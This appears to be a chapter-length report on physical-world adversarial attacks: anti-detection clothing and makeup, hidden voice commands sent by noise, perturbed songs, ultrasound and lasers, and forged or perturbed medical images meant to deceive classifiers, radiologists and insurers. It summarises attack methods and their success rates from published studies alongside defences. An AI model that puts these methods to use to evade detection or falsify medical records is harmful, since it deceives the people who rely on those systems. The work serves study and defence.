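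In the same month, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) reported similar limits in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. They photographed a person in printed sweatshirts at ten locations. The best shirts hid the wearer from YOLO v2 about half the time but worked poorly against other detectors. Wu's team also simulated crumpled fabric and found that this made the pattern less effective, the opposite of what Xu's team found. They attribute this to the added difficulty of searching for a pattern. The difference may also come from the folds, which Xu's team measured on real shirts and Wu's team generated at random.

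As controls, Wu and colleagues also tested posters of their best pattern held upside down and of a similar-looking part of a Seurat painting. The upside-down pattern performed poorly, and in digital tests the Seurat was not consistently better than a plain grey patch. So a busy, colourful print gains little from merely looking like an adversarial one.

Later designs covered more of the body. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates of up to 100% for a person standing still and 77% for one in motion, again against YOLO v2. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues noted that a single printed patch can fail badly when the camera angle changes. They made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from cloth covered in the pattern, so that part of the pattern faces the camera from every side.

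### CV Dazzle

In 2010, three years before the altered photographs that AlexNet labelled as ostriches, the artist Adam Harvey wanted to defeat a face detector. For his master's thesis at New York University, he designed makeup and hairstyles to do so. In *CV Dazzle*, his account of the project, Harvey explains that the name refers to "dazzle", the bold painting on First World War battleships that made it hard to judge their size and direction. CV stands for computer vision.

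Harvey targeted the Viola-Jones detector, then the standard way for software to find faces. The detector, which is not a deep network, compares light and dark areas in a small window of the picture. It passes the window through 20 to 25 stages of increasingly complex checks and rejects it if it fails any stage. Harvey used a search program to find out which features the detector used to find a face, chiefly dark areas around the eyes, a steady nose bridge and symmetry. He then put light makeup where the detector relied on darkness and dark makeup where it relied on light, or let hair fall across the nose bridge and one eye.

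Harvey reports testing five looks against four versions of the detector that came with OpenCV, a free software library. The looks blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. He published the code, so anyone can repeat the test. He used still photographs with passport-style poses and lighting, and warns that overhead light would change the results. His table doesn't include results for the same faces without makeup. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*, which published three of the looks, reports that they also worked against Facebook's software at the time.

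Sharif and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea, though not for Harvey's own looks. They also worked with digital pictures, altering photographs of 20 faces to evade Viola-Jones, and succeeded with 19. When they added accessories such as a blond wig, glasses or a winter hat, they succeeded with all 20 and could make much smaller changes to the faces themselves.

Many writers described CV Dazzle as a defence against face recognition, and Harvey objects to that description. His makeup attacked face detection, the step that finds a face in the picture, so that the recognition software would have no face to compare with known faces. If the detector still found the face, the makeup might do little to prevent a match.

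According to Harvey, security companies stopped using Viola-Jones between about 2013 and 2016, and he has advised against the first five looks since 2016. But in June 2020 the project's site, CV Dazzle (2020), still gave "Yes" as the answer to whether CV Dazzle worked, followed by an explanation that it depended on the algorithm. That year he designed two new looks to counter neural networks, but his page gives no test results for them.

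Harvey was more careful with HyperFace, a 2015 fabric pattern that fills the picture with decoy faces. He writes that it does not make anyone invisible and that he never sold it, because its value as camouflage was temporary.

### The Dazzle Club

In August 2019, four London artists founded a group with a similar name, the Dazzle Club, after Argent admitted to using facial recognition on the King's Cross estate, which it ran. Until 2021 its members led silent walks through the city with geometric shapes painted on their faces.

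The founders described the paint both as camouflage and as a way to draw attention to surveillance. Emily Roderick said "We're hiding in plain sight" in Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Face masks to decoy t-shirts* (2019). On another walk she told Coda Story that she was painting a man's face so that algorithms would not recognise that a face was there. There appears to be no published test of that claim against the cameras on the route. Paint that followed Harvey's early designs would have targeted a detector that he says the industry had already abandoned. The group describes its work as raising awareness and building trust, without claiming any rate of success against face detection.

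The walks took place during a dispute over police use of facial recognition. PRI's *London's Dazzle Club uses makeup to protest police use of facial recognition* (2020) reported that London had about 420,000 surveillance cameras, compared with 30,000 in Washington, D.C., and that police planned to use facial recognition across London. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, compared this to "a constant police lineup". Protest was riskier in Moscow, where police reportedly arrested activists over a similar face-paint protest, according to KSL's *With painted faces, artists fight facial recognition tech*. The paint would have made the protesters easy for officers to spot, whether or not it fooled the cameras.

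### Clothing on sale in 2026

By 2026, companies were selling adversarial designs as ordinary clothing. Hill's Guardian article *'Adversarial clothing'* (2026) quoted Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, who thought a single celebrity could make such garments mainstream. He listed "the practicality of protection" among their merits, along with fashion and public debate. Adversarial Apparel promises more in *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts*, which advertises patterns that disrupt facial recognition, body mapping and object detection under a heading that includes the word "Untraceable".

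The market for anti-surveillance clothing was active that summer. Euronews' *Anti-tracking fashion* (2026) covered a startup making clothes against AI cameras, and *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) described a crowdfunding campaign due to close on 5 September. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) reported that European designers were also trying infrared lights and signal-blocking accessories. In *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don't expect an invisibility cloak*, Vargas (2026) judged that the patterns confuse only certain systems and work better as a statement than as reliable protection.

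No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of these garments, so the academic shirts are the nearest evidence. Researchers designed those shirts to fool a known detector, but the shirts still hid a moving wearer only about half the time at short range. A customer does not know which software a given camera uses. The T-shirt studies also measured whether a detector found a person, not whether a system could recognise an uncovered face. A print on the chest leaves the face visible, so a claim that a garment defeats facial recognition needs separate evidence.

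### Protection or a public statement

The history of CV Dazzle shows how quickly a new model can make a pattern useless. Protesters get little warning, because a camera looks the same after a software update. Someone who escapes detection today may also be found later, when the police search recorded footage with newer software. Harvey replies that CV Dazzle is a technique, not one fixed pattern, and that camouflage has always had to change with its surroundings. This answers the criticism that the idea has failed, but ordinary wearers still depend on an expert to keep redesigning and testing the patterns.

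Bold patterns also attract people's attention. Communications of the ACM quotes the objection that makeup resembling a mime artist's won't help anyone trying to be inconspicuous. Sharif and colleagues made the same criticism of Harvey's work, which is why they chose glasses. But for the artists, being conspicuous is part of the purpose. Dazed's *How to hide from Big Brother* (2014) called the patterns "hyper-visible" and described the attention they attract as a public protest in itself. One design seems unlikely to suit both a shopper who wants to be able to deny evading a camera, as glasses allow, and a protester who wants to be asked about cameras, as face paint invites.

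Other sensors are a problem for all of these designs. Harvey acknowledges that his early looks worked only in visible light and that evading systems with several cameras or infrared sensors would take a different approach. Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, which makeup and printed shirts don't change.

The most serious practical risk is false confidence. Wearers get no sign that the pattern has failed, so they may go somewhere or do something they would otherwise have avoided. This hardly matters on an art walk in London, but a dissident could be arrested. In 2020, Harvey advised artists and journalists on his site to have a technologist check a design against a specific algorithm before relying on it, but few people buying a hoodie could do that.

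Harvey also answers academics who find such projects too individualistic. He argues that personal experiments can lead to collective action, and that a strong response to mass surveillance needs both legal and technical tools. The New York Times commissioned a look in 2013, and activists, musicians and children's makeup parties borrowed the idea, which is some evidence that his work reached people. It is much harder to establish whether any of this changed a law or a police policy. The message could backfire if people conclude that they can escape facial recognition with a little paint and therefore need no law against it.

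The evidence that the clothing and makeup protect people from surveillance is weak. They can still serve as protest if they don't fool cameras, as long as nobody sells them with a promise that they do.

Much of the coverage of the clothes and makeup sympathised with the attacker as a citizen defending her privacy, whereas nobody had wanted the person putting stickers on the stop sign to succeed. Hill reports growing public concern in Britain about misuse of facial recognition and about its higher error rates for black and Asian people. The technical papers often described the attacker less sympathetically. Thys and colleagues, for example, warned of intruders sneaking past security cameras with a piece of cardboard. Military organisations were also interested in such attacks. RAND, an American research institute, later tested printed patches with drones, and a T-shirt from Intel featured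 in defence publicity.

Harvey recognized this ambiguity from the start. In a 2010 statement quoted by Shostack + Friends (2010), he wrote that he did not aim to help criminals, but that "artists sometimes look like criminals and vice versa", so privacy had to be for everyone. Fixing detectors raises the same ambiguity, because a detector that clothing cannot fool would help cars avoid pedestrians but would also be better at tracking people through a city.

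## Hidden voice commands to phones and smart speakers

Attacks on voice assistants are meant to make a device act on a command that its owner never gave and may not notice, whereas adversarial clothing is meant to make a machine miss something. Phones and smart speakers listen constantly for a wake phrase such as "OK Google", and they pick up any sound nearby, including the television.

Researchers have hidden voice commands in three ways, which news stories often treated as one. They distorted speech until people took it for noise, altered ordinary recordings so that software transcribed them as something else, and sent signals that microphones pick up but people cannot hear. The methods differ in how close the attacker must be, what the attacker must know, and who can fix the weakness.

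### Commands that sound like noise

Speech recognition software typically cuts a recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each one to a short list of numbers describing its dominant frequencies. This discards much of what people use to understand speech. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) exploited this loss, building on an earlier paper, *Cocaine Noodles*. The researchers' program converted a spoken command into these numbers and back into sound, adding noise in the process. They adjusted the settings by hand until they could no longer understand the command but the phone still recognised it. This was a black-box attack, because they needed only the phone's transcripts.

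The researchers played the resulting audio in a conference room to a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google Now, with recorded background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. Paid online workers transcribed the same commands.

| Command | Phones recognised it, normal | Phones recognised it, distorted | People understood it, normal | People understood it, distorted |
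|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The workers could understand the distorted "Call 911". The researchers had wrongly thought it unintelligible, probably because they already knew the words. But the workers could replay each recording and earned a bonus for getting it right, so they may have understood more than a phone's owner would on hearing it once.

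A white-box version, aimed at the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx, was far harder for people to understand. The program shortened each speech sound to about four frames, where a speaker might take a dozen. Only one of 377 transcriptions by human listeners conveyed the right meaning. One command took 32 hours to make because the program had to repeatedly play its attempts through a loudspeaker and record them. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) argues that the finished sound works only with that loudspeaker, and only against an older type of recogniser that neural networks were replacing. It describes a black-box method that takes seconds.

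*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) repeated both attacks and found that current recognisers resisted them much better than earlier ones. The survey attributes some of this resistance to makers designing assistants to respond less to noisy audio, so that they would not wake by accident. People could also partly understand some of the commands that were supposed to be unintelligible.

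### Recordings with a second transcript

The closest relative of the panda in sound came from Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They started with a recording $x$ and looked for a quiet perturbation $\delta$ that would make a recogniser transcribe it as a chosen sentence $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x + \delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

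The constant $c$ balances the size of the perturbation against the loss $\ell$ for the answer the attacker wants, as a constant did in the search that produced the ostriches. The limit $\tau$ caps the perturbation's loudness relative to the recording. Each time the program found a solution, it lowered $\tau$ and tried again, until it could find no quieter one.

The attack succeeded on DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, for all 100 recordings, with ten target sentences each. On average the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about a thirty-fifth as high. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech and output nothing for recordings of speech. The single-step method behind the panda could not produce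 a chosen sentence, which they took as evidence that Goodfellow's linear explanation does not hold for audio.

But they had to feed the recordings to DeepSpeech as files. The attack failed when a loudspeaker played them and a microphone picked them up, so it presented, in the paper's words, "a limited real-world threat".

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) worked on that gap in *CommanderSong*. They hid commands in songs and allowed for loudspeaker and background noise when searching for suitable changes to the audio. They targeted Kaldi, another open-source recogniser. They knew of no commercial device that used it, so they recorded the songs on an iPhone and passed the recordings to Kaldi. Their success rates of up to 96% measure the share of words recognised, not the share of complete commands.

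The change to a song also had to be much louder for the attack to work through the air. In songs fed to Kaldi as files, the perturbation had at most about 4% of the song's power. In songs made for loudspeakers, it had roughly 70%, based on the reported signal-to-noise ratios. None of the 204 people in a listening survey could identify a word of any command. However, about 65% noticed something abnormal in the loudspeaker versions, and many blamed the loudspeaker or a radio.

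Yuan and colleagues then tried the songs on a dictation app from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech-recognition company, without access to its model. The app transcribed "open the door" and "good night" every time, but never "airplane mode on". It only typed the words and did not carry out the commands. None of the songs they tried worked on DeepSpeech.

### Ultrasound and lasers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used ordinary spoken commands and shifted them above 20 kHz, beyond human hearing. A flaw in the microphone shifts them back. Let $m(t)$ be the spoken command and $f_c$ an ultrasonic frequency. The attacker plays

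$$s_{\text{in}}(t) = \big(1 + m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

An ideal microphone would produce a signal proportional to the sound it receives. A real one adds a small squared term:

$$s_{\text{out}}(t) = A\, s_{\text{in}}(t) + B\, s_{\text{in}}^2(t)$$

Because $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\theta$, the squared term contains a part without any ultrasound:

$$\frac{B}{2}\big(1 + m(t)\big)^2 = \frac{B}{2} + B\,m(t) + \frac{B}{2}\,m(t)^2$$

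The middle term is the original command at its normal pitch. The device filters out the remaining ultrasound and sends the command to the recogniser, which transcribes it correctly. The attack exploits the microphone rather than a mistake by the model, so it is not an adversarial example in the strict sense.

The range depended mostly on the hardware. With laboratory equipment, an iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 cm away and an iPhone 7 Plus from 18 cm, although both ran Siri. A portable transmitter, made from a Samsung phone and less than $3 of parts, reached 27 cm. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" 100% of the time in office noise but only 30% in simulated street noise. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a separate study, reported a range of more than three metres with an Android phone. An attacker can't extend the range just by turning up the power, because a loudspeaker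 has the same flaw as a microphone and starts to make the command audible.

Lasers let attackers send commands from much farther away. In *Light Commands* (2020), first made public in November 2019, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues varied a laser's brightness in step with a recorded command. When the beam hit a device's microphone, it produced an electrical signal as if the microphone had picked up the sound. The laser worked through closed windows, but the attacker needed a clear view of the device and had to aim carefully, with a telephoto lens for long distances.

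| Attack | Tested on | Through the air? | Range | Success | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, black-box | Google Now on two phones | Yes | Up to 3.5 m | 40% to 95%, by command | Transcripts only |
| Carlini and colleagues, white-box | CMU Sphinx | Yes | Tested at 0.5 m | 82% | Full |
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech | No | None | 100% | Full |
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | Yes | Tested at 1.5 m | 60% to 96% of words | Full |
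| Zhang and colleagues | 16 products, including phones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi | Yes, as ultrasound | 2 to 175 cm | 15 of 16 accepted commands | None |
| Sugawara and colleagues | 17 speakers, phones and other products | By light | 5 m to at least 110 m | All 17 obeyed | None |

The two attacks that reached the most products, ultrasound and lasers, did not exploit the model, so retraining the recogniser is no obvious remedy. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound, and note that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted the attack well. Some manufacturers cover the microphone's chip with opaque resin, which should help against lasers, but when Sugawara and colleagues did this, light on the microphone's membrane still produced a signal. Microphone and device makers would have to make these changes, which would not protect devices already in people's homes. Software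 may catch some attacks, since the recovered speech is slightly distorted. In a very small test, a program correctly distinguished it from ordinary recordings in all 14 samples.

Developers of speech recognisers can do more about noise commands and altered songs. In Yuan and colleagues' test, lowering the sampling rate of incoming audio cut the songs' success rate to 8% or less, while 91% of ordinary input still worked. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier that caught 99.8% of their black-box commands, but only about 70% of their white-box ones.

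### The dollhouse and the Whopper

The public learned of the problem through television in January 2017, when a San Diego station covered a six-year-old in Texas who had reportedly ordered a dollhouse through her parents' Amazon Echo. The presenter repeated the phrase "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), Echo speakers in viewers' homes then tried to order dollhouses too. Fortune (2017) repeated the station's claim that some of the speakers had placed orders.

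Snopes, a fact-checking site, could not confirm that the broadcast led to any orders. Amazon told Snopes that buyers must confirm a purchase by saying "yes", and Snopes found the same when it tried to order on two devices. The broadcast may well have activated some speakers, but the story that it caused a wave of unwanted dollhouse orders appears to be a legend.

Three months later, Burger King set off smart speakers on purpose. In a 15-second advertisement, described in Kell (2017), *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, an actor said "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The line set off Google Home speakers, which were supposed to read out the burger's Wikipedia entry. Google soon appeared to block the trigger, as IBTimes UK reported in *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*. Roberts (2017), in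 *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, called the stunt outrageous but not illegal. The advertising industry gave it several awards, which are listed in D&AD's *Google Home of The Whopper*. Google had earlier done the same thing by accident, according to TechRadar, when people in one of its own commercials said "OK Google".

Neither event required any knowledge of machine learning, and nobody hid the command. The speakers responded because they accepted any voice, and hidden-command attacks on smart speakers relied on the same weakness.

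### The headlines of May 2018

Press interest peaked on 10 May 2018, when the New York Times reported on hidden commands and technology sites followed. Morris (2018), in *Undetectable Commands for Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa Raise Serious Security Risks*, mentioned smart locks and bank accounts, but also called the new work, a paper by Carlini and Wagner, "strictly an academic exercise". The paper's attack did not target Siri or Alexa and did not work when the audio was played through the air. MacRumors (2018) quoted Carlini as "confident" that his team would soon succeed against any smart device on the market.

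Some retellings mixed up the experiments. Android Police (2018) wrote that the 2016 team had sent commands to devices like Google Home and Amazon Echo, but the team's paper reports tests on phones. Slashdot's *Siri, Alexa, and Google Assistant Can Be Controlled By Inaudible Commands* quoted a report of "subsonic" commands in music and YouTube videos. Subsonic sound is too low to hear. The experiments with inaudible commands used ultrasound, which is too high to hear, and the commands in songs were at audible frequencies. Privacy International's *Inaudible sounds can activate AI assistants* went from inaudible commands that made phones dial numbers to commands hidden in music that could wire money.

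No experiment had shown a single attack that was inaudible, could spread like a song and worked on any product, though a reader could easily imagine one.

According to Morris, Amazon replied that it had taken steps to keep its speaker secure, Google pointed to features that mitigate such commands, and Apple noted that a user must unlock an iPhone before Siri will open an app.

### Voice matching, confirmation and limits

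Voice matching, which restricts a device to its owner's voice, would have stopped the Burger King advertisement but is weaker against a determined attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and woke it with 35 of 89 other synthetic voices. Sugawara and colleagues found that voice matching was off by default on smart speakers.

Amazon's spoken confirmation for purchases protects against orders triggered by a stray sentence on television, but an attacker who can send one hidden command can also send a hidden "yes". Amazon also lets customers require a code or turn off voice purchasing. A code helps only if the device limits wrong guesses, and Sugawara and colleagues found that some systems did not. Lights and spoken replies can alert an owner who is in the room, although an attacker could first silence the replies by setting the volume to zero.

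The most reliable protection is to limit what voice commands can do, because such a limit works however the command reaches the device. MacRumors reported that anyone asking Siri to unlock a front door also had to enter the phone's passcode, if one was set, and that Apple's HomePod speaker could not unlock doors at all.

9to5Google (2018) reported that there was no sign of hidden commands in use outside the laboratory, though Carlini assumed that criminals already employed people with his skills. No documented criminal case seems to have emerged since. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) suggests one reason: most new methods for hiding commands still needed white-box knowledge or restricted conditions.

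Companies have since begun to build assistants on language models that process speech directly, without a separate transcript. Tests of transcription software are weak evidence of how these models respond to distorted speech or altered songs, so the failed attacks recorded in 2023 offer little reassurance. Ultrasound and laser attacks act before any model is involved, so a better model would not by itself stop them. If the new assistants can also send messages and spend money on a loosely worded request, limits on voice commands will matter more than they did for a speaker that played music.

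### Why no sound became as famous as the panda

Any explanation of why audio examples are less famous than the panda is interpretation, but the medium probably matters a lot. The panda figure presents the attack as an equation in pictures that works on a printed page, and sound has no equivalent. To appreciate an altered recording, the reader has to play two clips and trust a transcript. Carlini and Wagner illustrated theirs with two overlaid waveforms, which few people outside the field could interpret.

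The panda example also has one memorable wrong answer, while hidden commands had many, mostly dull ones such as "turn on airplane mode", and nobody notices a successful attack. The use of sound rather than images can only be part of the explanation, because researchers put sound clips and videos online, and the ultrasound attack had a catchy name. Burger King may also have already given the public a simpler example. By the time the altered recordings made headlines, millions of people could picture a voice on television giving orders to a smart speaker, which they could understand without knowing about neural networks.

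## Altered medical images and health policy

In 2018, researchers at Harvard and MIT argued that the person with a reason to alter a medical image may be the doctor who took it or the insurer who has to pay for the treatment, whereas someone who tricks a phone or a car is usually an outsider. They made this argument after attacking three medical image classifiers of their own.

### Eyes, lungs and skin

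Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built classifiers to detect eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They modelled these classifiers on well-known published systems and trained them on public images. Each classifier gave one of two answers.

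The researchers attacked with invisible perturbations and visible patches. They computed the perturbations by repeating the method behind the panda example 20 times, pulling back any pixel value that had changed by more than a fixed limit. They made the patches with the method behind the toaster sticker. For the black-box attacks, they computed the changes on a separately trained network of the same design and relied on them to fool the target network too. As a control, they pasted patches made from ordinary medical images.

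| Test images | Accuracy, retina | Accuracy, chest X-ray | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible perturbation, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

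With only two possible answers, an accuracy of 0% means the attack reversed every answer. The black-box rows matter more for fraud, but the attacker in those tests had the advantage of knowing the target network's design. Finlayson and colleagues argue that a fraudster could often guess the design, because most successful medical classifiers adapt one of a few public networks, but they did not attack an actual product.

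### The argument about money

A year later, *Science* published *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), in which Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, now including legal scholars, used the experiment to make a policy argument. The article describes the experiment in one paragraph. The US National Library of Medicine indexes the article under "Fraud" and "Insurance Claim Review".

Its first premise, that payments depend on diagnoses, is hard to dispute. American insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to codes for each diagnosis and treatment, so a different code can mean a different payment or none.

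The second premise is that people already skew medical records in their own favor. The article describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry and says that "upcoding", or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided, is rampant. Other practices are harder to judge. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to list the diseases that make up metabolic syndrome instead of billing for the syndrome itself, which insurers would probably refuse to cover. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the codes to avoid a refusal. Insurers have the opposite interest, and the 2018 preprint describes a hypothetical insurer that adds noise to mildly abnormal retinal photographs to avoid paying for eye surgery. The evidence for this premise is good, but all of it concerns codes and written records. Neither paper gives an example of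 anyone altering an image to fool a classifier.

The third premise, that software will approve claims, is a forecast. In the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues called it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses. They had some grounds for this. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised the first image-reading software that could make a diagnosis without a clinician. By 2019, according to the *Science* article, many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text in support of claims. But both papers give only hypothetical cases of an image classifier deciding a payment.

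The main example is a dermatologist who earns a fee for each mole removed. Before paying, the insurer runs a photograph of each mole through a melanoma classifier. A dishonest dermatologist would first send photographs of another patient's melanoma. An invisible perturbation, which leaves the patient's own skin recognisable, would be worth the trouble only after the insurer responded by checking that the skin belonged to the right patient. Gilmer and colleagues had objected that an attacker could more easily put a bag over a stop sign than perturb it. The mole example partly answers this kind of objection, but only if insurers close off the easier frauds first.

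The insurer would also hold the classifier. If a dermatologist saw only approvals and refusals, they would have to work from labels alone, and the turtle's makers typically needed millions of queries for attacks using only labels. A dermatologist could not submit that many images, so they would have to rely on transfer. In the preprint's skin test, the classifier still correctly labelled 37.9% of the pictures altered for a transfer attack.

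In other respects, medical images suit an attacker better than road signs do. Clinics take pictures from standard positions in controlled light, so the doubts about moving cameras hardly apply. Specialists also disagree about borderline cases. If a cheat altered only the images of those cases, an auditor who examined the mole could not prove the classifier wrong. This is probably the most persuasive part of the argument, because it explains how the fraud could survive a human check.

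*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) adds a technical objection, reporting that software could easily detect the altered images, even though medical classifiers were easier to attack than classifiers of ordinary photographs. Such detection would help an insurer against a careless attacker, but less against one who knows about the software and designs the perturbation to fool both it and the classifier. Researchers had already broken a series of promising defences in this way.

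Some manipulations would leave nothing to detect. Rotating a picture to a carefully chosen angle can change a classifier's answer, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. Finlayson and colleagues place this in an ethical grey zone. They also imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and picks phrases for the record that will get the prescription past an insurer's risk model.

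### Tumours that were never there

In the same year, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (*CT-GAN*, 2019) showed how to corrupt a diagnosis in a different way, by changing what a lung CT scan appeared to show so that people would misread it too.

Their program cuts a small cube out of the three-dimensional scan, blanks its centre and uses a neural network to fill the gap. One network was trained on cubes containing large nodules, the rounded growths that can indicate lung cancer, so it fills the gap with a nodule. Another was trained on cubes with only tiny, harmless nodules, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue. The program then adds noise to match the scanner's and pastes the cube back.

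Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first read 80 scans without knowing that 60 were fakes. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of cases with an added tumour and saw no cancer in 94% of cases where the program had removed it. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removals, although each figure is based on only five scans. A cancer-screening program that had won a $1 million competition did no better than the radiologists in the first trial.

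Mirsky and colleagues also connected a hidden device to a CT scanner's network in a working hospital and used it to intercept and alter scans on their way to storage. They found that hospitals commonly leave this internal traffic unencrypted. They suggest that attackers' motives could include removing a political candidate and faking an injury for an insurance payout.

Although Mirsky and colleagues describe the result as an adversarial machine-learning attack, it differs from the panda in an important way. Let $r(x)$ be what a competent person sees in an image $x$, and $f(x)$ the software's answer. For an original image $x$ and an altered one $x'$, the two cases are

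$$\text{panda: } r(x') = r(x),\; f(x') \neq r(x') \qquad\quad \text{forged scan: } r(x') \neq r(x),\; f(x') = r(x')$$

The classifier misreads the altered panda, which still looks like a panda. When a lung scan has been forged to show a tumour, however, software that reports the tumour has read the image correctly. The error is in the image, which no longer matches the patient. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) therefore treats such scans as a form of image forgery, alongside older methods such as copying part of one picture into another.

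The two problems need different remedies. A perfectly robust classifier would defeat the panda attack but would still report the forged tumour. A radiologist who looks at the picture is a good check on an invisible perturbation, because the software's answer won't match what the picture shows, but a poor one on a forgery. The *Science* article's proposal would help with both. The scanner or camera would compute a "fingerprint", or hash, of each image as it took it. This short code changes if anyone alters even one pixel, so investigators could later compare the stored code with the image that the software received. The hash would not expose a rotated camera or a patch stuck to the lens, because these change the picture before the device records it.

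### Real and fake mammograms

*Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018) had already tried forging breast X-rays. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested both software and people on a larger scale. They trained a classifier on mammograms from a Pittsburgh hospital system, then used neural networks to insert or remove signs of cancer in the test images. The classifier had labelled 363 of the original images correctly, but the forged versions changed its answer for 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting them did so in 209 of 319. The classifier was not strong, as it had found only 44 of the 74 real cancers.

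Five breast radiologists then judged in two rounds whether images were real or fake, with equal numbers of each. Between rounds, they studied 100 fake images beside the originals.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes spotted, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
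| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Training helped two of the five radiologists, and one of those two then doubted half of the real images. Even the best result would be hard to use in a clinic, where fakes would be rare. If one mammogram in 10,000 were forged, a radiologist who spots 70% of fakes and recognises 95% of real images would probably catch the forgery, but would also flag about 500 real mammograms as fake. The radiologists worked with images at reduced resolution and did not make diagnoses, so the study cannot show how many patients such forgeries would harm.

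### The panda in a radiology journal

Many radiologists may have first met adversarial examples through the panda figure. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) reprinted it in *Convolutional neural networks*, an introduction to the technology for radiologists, two months after Finlayson's preprint appeared. The caption describes the figure fairly, but a radiologist would notice a scan labelled as absurdly as that panda, whereas the preprint's attack on a borderline mole could pass unnoticed.

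The specialist press covered both of Finlayson's papers. Ridley reported on the preprint for the radiology site AuntMinnie in *Is artificial intelligence vulnerable to cyberattacks?* The site's headline for the *Science* article was *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, which fits the argument better because the suspected attackers were doctors and insurers authorized to handle the images. A news story that BINUS University reposted as *Bracing Medical AI Systems for Attacks* claimed that the team had modified "a few pixels", but the invisible attack could change every pixel slightly. Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* reported that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care.

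*Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019), an essay prompted by the article, concluded more broadly that adversarial examples raise doubts about whether deep learning can "survive in the real world". Finlayson and colleagues had warned against that reading, writing that adversarial noise has almost no chance of occurring by accident and so does not show that a model is unreliable in ordinary use.

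The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government agency, also simplified the article. In April 2019 it told readers of its patient-safety site that Finlayson and colleagues wanted regulators to assess devices for resilience to these attacks. The article is more hesitant, warning that holding back vulnerable software until it is resilient might do more harm than good, and that acting early could lock regulators into "inaccurate threat models". Its concrete proposal was the fingerprint. Medical writers also repeated the fraud scenarios. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review for eye specialists, called the retinal example "hypothetical but intriguing".

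### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the FDA addressed manipulated inputs in draft guidance for makers of devices that use AI. It calls the threat "Model Evasion" and warns that attackers "could intentionally craft or modify input samples to deceive models". It suggests adversarial training and strict input checks, and asks makers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. The minimum tests it lists, feeding the software malformed inputs and trying to break into it, don't require adversarial examples. The FDA also recommends hashes, but lists them under a different threat, in which someone slips false data into a system.

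The draft is not binding. Blue Goat Cyber, a company that advises device makers, still described it as a draft in October 2026. The FDA's general cybersecurity guidance for devices, which it updated in early 2026, is also non-binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). An earlier version of that guidance named authenticity, including integrity, as a security objective, which is more relevant to forged scans than to invisible noise.

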